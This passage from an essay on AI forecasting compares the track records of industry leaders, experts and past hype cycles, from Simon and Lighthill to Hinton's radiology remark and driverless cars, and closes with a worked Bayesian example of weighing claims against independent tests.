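Leaders of AI companies see unreleased models, which should help them forecast, but bold predictions also attract investors, staff and attention. Their record fits both influences. They foresaw the direction of progress better than most people, but tended to predict it would come sooner than it did.

LEAP's industry experts did not forecast much faster progress than its economists, which is evidence against the idea that working in the industry makes people exaggerate. Of 408 comparisons between groups of experts, 32 showed statistically significant differences. The Forecasting Research Institute calls this similar to chance, although chance alone would produce about 20. The excess is modest, and the comparisons overlap, so any difference between professions is small.

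This doesn't show that company staff are unbiased. People at leading AI laboratories made up 18% of those invited to LEAP but only 8% of those who responded, and those who didn't respond may hold different views. LEAP also pays experts up to $2,000 a year plus prizes for accuracy, while earlier surveys, including those by AI Impacts, paid people the same regardless of accuracy. An employee who gains nothing by impressing an investor may give a more sober forecast than the same company's chief executive does in public debate.

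Other employers create incentives too. Policy researchers have more work if AI seems important, and academics may lose more standing by predicting a breakthrough that doesn't happen than by failing to predict a real one. These pressures are plausible, but no study here has measured them. Superforecasters earn their reputation through accuracy, which gives them less reason to please an audience, but they still made the largest underestimates in 2022. LEAP itself received money from Open Philanthropy, a major funder of work on AI risk.

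Forecasters can also misjudge other people's incentives. Many respondents to the AI Digest's survey expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores on Cybench, because a model that is good at hacking would attract scrutiny. Epoch AI thinks this is one reason the survey's forecast was 20 points too low.

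## What past cycles of AI hype say about present claims

People have been forecasting AI since the 1950s, and sceptics often cite the early forecasts as a reason to distrust new ones. They argue that past waves of enthusiasm about AI ended in disappointment and that the present wave is of the same kind. Muehlhauser (2016), a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, examined the first of these premises by reading histories of the field and tracing famous predictions back to their original sources.

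How much past hype should lower confidence in present claims depends on whether people were wrong about what AI would be able to do, when it would be able to do it, or how quickly others would adopt it.

### The optimists of the 1950s and 1960s

In November 1957, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon told a banquet of operations researchers in Pittsburgh that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years. In the published version of the talk, *Heuristic Problem Solving*, Simon and Newell (1958) also predicted that a computer would prove an important new mathematical theorem by then. One chess expert, quoted in Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon*, recalled reading about the program behind the forecast and laughing, because "I knew too much about chess". Hindsight may have coloured that memory, but expertise in chess seems to have been more useful than expertise in AI for judging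 this forecast.

The best chess programs were still well below master level in 1968, according to AGIRecord, and no computer beat the world champion until IBM's Deep Blue did in 1997. Simon was right that a computer could do it, but it took forty years instead of ten. In his email exchange with Rapaport, *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (1998), Simon called the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology", but the ten-year date would have misled anyone who planned around it.

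In 1960 Simon wrote that machines would be capable, within twenty years, "of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser points out that people usually quote this without its context, in which Simon expected humans to keep an advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face. Simon's prediction about what machines could do by 1980 was still badly wrong. The context softens his claim about jobs more than his claim about ability, since people can keep a job that a machine could do if the machine is more valuable elsewhere.

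Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him making an even bolder forecast, that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person would exist in three to eight years. The forecast is often attributed to Minsky, but he denied making it, and it may be invented. The article also claimed that the robot Shakey could explore the moon for months without instructions from Earth, when it could barely get down a straight corridor.

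Most of Simon and Minsky's colleagues were probably more cautious. In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists working in or near AI, 27% expected human-level intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later than that. The survey came near the end of the boom, so some of them may already have lowered their hopes. The median forecast in AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a collection of published forecasts, put human-level AI 30 years away, and all six forecasts made before 1980 put it less than 30 years away. If early forecasters had been no more optimistic than later ones, the chance of that would be (1/2)^6, or 1.6%. AI Impacts also found that people who made public statements gave dates roughly a decade earlier than similar people who answered surveys. A history of hype built from famous quotations will therefore exaggerate how optimistic experts were as a group.

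Outsiders could have found sceptics at the time. At a 1961 panel, John Pierce, the head of research at Bell Labs, answered Minsky's optimistic bets by asking how long everyone would have to wait, though he said he was no expert on computers. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, thought that machines smarter than people were a long way off. Muehlhauser guesses that he might have believed the hype after fewer than 15 hours of study, mostly talking to optimists, but that 40 hours would probably have brought him closer to Shannon's view. He made this guess knowing how things turned out.

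### ELIZA's users

Hands-on experience misled people in the 1960s too. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations. Its best-known version imitated a psychotherapist by finding a keyword in the user's sentence and applying a fixed rule. For example, it could turn "I am unhappy" into "How long have you been unhappy?"

In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum recalled that his secretary had watched him work on ELIZA for months, but after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. He was startled that such brief contact could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

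These users overestimated what a system could already do, even though they were using it themselves. ELIZA's role as a therapist made the mistake easy, because a therapist can answer a statement with a question without knowing any facts. A user would have learned more about ELIZA's abilities by asking for the capital of France than by talking about their mother for an hour. Weizenbaum's anecdotes can't show how common the mistake was, but they do show that a pleasant conversation is weak evidence of understanding, because a program with almost no knowledge could produce one.

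### From the Lighthill report to the expert-systems boom

By 1972 Britain's Science Research Council had commissioned an outside opinion on AI from James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician. He described the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, 1973) as a lay person's view after two months of reading and discussion. Lighthill found researchers disappointed with 25 years of work, and blamed much of the disappointment on what he called the combinatorial explosion. If each chess position allows about 30 moves, there are about 810,000 possible sequences of four moves and 656 billion of eight. A program that checks every sequence therefore needs a computer about 900 times as fast to look two moves further ahead in the same time. Methods that worked in a demonstration with a few coloured blocks could be impractical in an ordinary room.

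Some respected scientists wrote to Lighthill predicting an all-purpose machine intelligence in the 1980s and machines cleverer than people by 2000. Lighthill rightly rejected both forecasts. His judgement of particular tasks was worse. He thought recognising handwriting was "completely out of reach", but by the late 1990s machines were reading handwritten amounts on bank cheques.

In *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, stressed that Lighthill claimed no previous acquaintance with it. His complaint was fair, but Lighthill still foresaw the next 25 years better than the enthusiasts in the field did. Lighthill refused to speculate beyond 2000, so citing his report against today's systems stretches it past the limit he set. In Britain, the report damaged academic confidence in AI for almost a decade.

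Lighthill had noticed that programs worked best when their designers built in detailed knowledge of one narrow problem. In the 1980s companies commercialized this approach with expert systems, which apply rules collected from human specialists. According to a history quoted by Muehlhauser, a system called R1 was saving the computer maker DEC an estimated $40 million a year by 1986, and the AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

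Then much of the industry collapsed. Rules were expensive to keep up to date, and systems often failed on cases their designers hadn't foreseen. The market for the specialised computers that ran many of these systems collapsed from 1987. R1 did useful work, but investors and vendors had overestimated how widely the method would apply.

Many AI researchers had warned that expectations were too high. At a 1984 panel, senior scientists introduced the term "AI winter" for the disaster they feared if expectations didn't fall. Muehlhauser concludes that the boom was mainly about narrow commercial products, and that after about 1973 few experts discussed human-level AI as a prospect for the next few decades. In 1984, an outsider would have formed more accurate expectations by listening to experienced researchers than to salespeople.

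### Radiologists and driverless cars

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that Hinton thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do the job better within five years, or ten at most. Gans, an economist who was in the audience, distinguishes Hinton's forecast about reading images, which was within his expertise, from his advice about training, which depended on many other things.

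Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists was bad. Mousa reports in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* that US training programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology positions in 2025, and that radiologists' average pay had risen by more than 48% since 2015. In one study of three hospitals, radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. Regulators and insurers have been reluctant to let software work without a doctor, and a model's accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage points at a hospital it wasn't trained on. According to The Decoder, Hinton later admitted that he had focused too narrowly on image analysis and misjudged the timing, but he still thought the direction was right.

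The forecast about ability has held up much better. In September 2025, *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* tested general-purpose models on 50 difficult cases. Radiologists diagnosed 83% correctly, trainees 45% and the best model 30%. Within three months, CRASH Lab's *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* reported that a new model had outscored the trainees on the same cases.

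A 2026 version of the test has 200 cases and also scores confidence. A confident correct answer earns full points, a confident wrong one loses as many, and "I don't know" scores zero. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reports that radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000 and the highest-scoring model 758. On correct diagnoses alone, the most accurate model nearly matched the radiologists. The models' main weakness was guessing when they should have answered "I don't know". So ten years after Hinton's remark, whether AI reads scans better than radiologists depends on the scans and the scoring.

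Hospitals have also adopted a technology too eagerly. Mousa describes early software that marked suspicious areas on mammograms. Trials looked promising, and by 2010 American clinicians were using it on about 74% of mammograms. But in a study of 43 clinics, the seven that adopted it carried out 20% more biopsies and found no more cancer. Whether hospitals adopt a tool doesn't prove whether it works, so their caution about newer models doesn't prove that those models can't read scans.

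Some of the best-known missed deadlines in AI were for driverless cars. In 2012 Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, said that ordinary people would be able to use the cars within five years. In October 2016 Elon Musk said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, but that didn't happen. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened a public taxi service with no one at the wheel in part of Phoenix in 2020, about three years after Brin's deadline. By 2025 it was providing hundreds of thousands of paid rides a week in several US cities, but most people still had no access to the service.

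| Claim | Ability | Date | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1957: a computer will be chess champion | Right | 30 years too early | No claim |
| Minsky, 1967: AI substantially solved in a generation | Much closer by 2026 | Far too early | No claim |
| Vendors, 1980s: expert systems will spread through industry | Right for some narrow tasks | Too early | Boom, then collapse |
| Hinton, 2016: AI will read scans better, so stop training radiologists | Right for some tasks, close for others | Somewhat early | Wrong |
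| Brin, 2012: driverless cars for ordinary people | Right in some cities | At least three years too early | Slower than expected |

The famous failures are therefore better evidence against the predicted dates and business plans than against the idea that machines would eventually do the task. But they aren't a random sample, because people remember bold forecasts that failed and may have forgotten forecasts that never came true in any form.

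### Whether experts' dates were better than anyone else's

A more systematic study seemed to show that expertise was no help in predicting when human-level AI would arrive. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analysed 95 such predictions, classing 62 as expert and 33 as non-expert. Both groups favoured dates 16 to 25 years ahead, which accounted for 34% of expert predictions and 39% of non-expert ones. Fifteen predictions that had already failed followed a similar pattern.

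Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that Armstrong and Sotala had misread a spreadsheet when comparing expert and non-expert predictions, and they agreed. The column they had used recorded how people arrived at a prediction, not whether they were experts. An expert who cited a trend in computing power counted as a non-expert, and a journalist who relied on experts' opinions could count as an expert. Five people, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil, appeared in both groups.

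Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the forecasters' backgrounds. The table combines those results with the median dates AI Impacts found in a cleaned set of 65 predictions from the data.

| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted more than 75 years | Median date, statements since 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
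| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2030 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |

The groups differ, but the last column covers only 41 people, and the two smallest groups had six each. The differences also don't show which group was most accurate, because most of the predicted dates were still in the future when Armstrong and Sotala collected them. People who expect general AI soon are more likely to choose a career building it, so AGI researchers' expectation of early dates may have led to their expertise rather than resulted from it.

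The fifteen failures are weaker evidence than they look, because until human-level AI arrives, only predictions whose dates have passed can be settled, and all of those have failed. Recent benchmark forecasts have the opposite bias, since early scoring catches only the forecasts that were too cautious. Armstrong and Sotala's data do show that experts disagree widely, with gaps of fifty years between their predictions. Many of them must be wrong, but AI Impacts points out in *Accuracy of AI Predictions* that their predictions taken together could still be informative.

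### Is the present wave of the same kind?

The second premise of the argument from hype depends on the reference class, the group of past cases used to set a starting probability. If the class is waves of AI enthusiasm, it has only two members. Muehlhauser found one wave of claims about general intelligence, which peaked between 1956 and 1973, and another about commercial expert systems. Someone who began with no idea how often such waves succeed, and then saw both fail, should still give the next one about a one-in-four chance of success.

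Counting individual claims gives a larger sample but little more independent evidence. Forecasters in the 1960s had similar methods and hopes, so their predictions tended to fail together. The result also depends on which claims are counted. Dated predictions of general intelligence have a very poor record, but recent forecasts of benchmark scores have mostly been too low. Errors can also go both ways within one survey. Levermore (2023) judged that AI had progressed faster than experts had predicted in 2016 in writing text and code, but more slowly in games and robotics.

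The consulting firm Gartner offers a broader class for comparison with its hype cycle, a curve on which expectations for a new technology rise to a peak, fall into a "trough of disillusionment" and then recover as people find productive uses. Technologies don't seem to follow the curve reliably enough for a boom to predict a crash and a recovery. In a 2016 review, Dedehayir and Steinert looked for the pattern in Gartner's own records and found inconsistencies. In 2024 *The Economist* estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go through the whole cycle, and that six in ten of those that fall into the trough never recover. The curve also tracks expectations, which can crash because investors paid too much for a technology that works.

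That distinction matters for the present wave, which resembles the 1980s in its spending and sales talk. If AI companies can't earn back what they have invested, their shares could collapse while their models go on writing software as well as before. R1 saved DEC money, and the expert-systems crash didn't change that. High revenue shows that customers are willing to pay, but they can pay for something that doesn't help, as they did with the mammogram software.

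The biggest difference between the present wave and earlier ones is that outsiders can check more of the claims. A reader of *Life* in 1970 had no way to find out that Shakey struggled with corridors. Today anyone can give a released model a task with a known answer, and independent evaluators can test it on thousands. Past hype is therefore a poor reason to dismiss a result that others have reproduced, but a much better reason to doubt an announcement about an unreleased system, which outsiders can check no more easily than in 1970.

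### Turning the record into a probability

Suppose that one in five claims made during such booms proves true. Nobody has measured this share properly, so the number is only illustrative. An AI company announces that its new model can do a certain job, and an independent test supports the claim. The test is ten times as likely to support a true claim as a false one.

Among 100 such claims, 20 are true and 80 are false. If the test supports 90% of the true claims and 9% of the false ones, it will support 18 true claims and about 7 false ones. A claim that passes therefore has a probability of 18/25.2, or about 71%. In terms of odds, the calculation is

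1/4 × 10 = 10/4, and 10/(10 + 4) ≈ 71%.

The table shows how the answer changes with the starting point and the strength of the evidence. The strength of a polished demonstration might be only 2 to 1, because a company can often produce one whether or not its product works.

| Share of such claims that prove true | After a demonstration (2 to 1) | After a good test (10 to 1) | After two independent good tests (100 to 1) |
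|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 34% | 84% |
| 20% | 33% | 71% | 96% |
| 50% | 67% | 91% | 99% |

After a demonstration, a sceptic who starts at 5% and an enthusiast who starts at 50% are 57 percentage points apart. After two good tests they are only 15 points apart, so their choice of reference class hardly matters. This holds only if the tests are independent, because two benchmarks built from the same leaked questions would count as little more than one.

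The evidence must also bear on the claim itself. A test on hospital scans can be strong evidence that a model reads scans well, but it is little help in predicting whether hospitals will employ fewer radiologists in five years. The record of missed dates and slow adoption should therefore count for much more in judging forecasts like that than in judging claims about what a model can do now.
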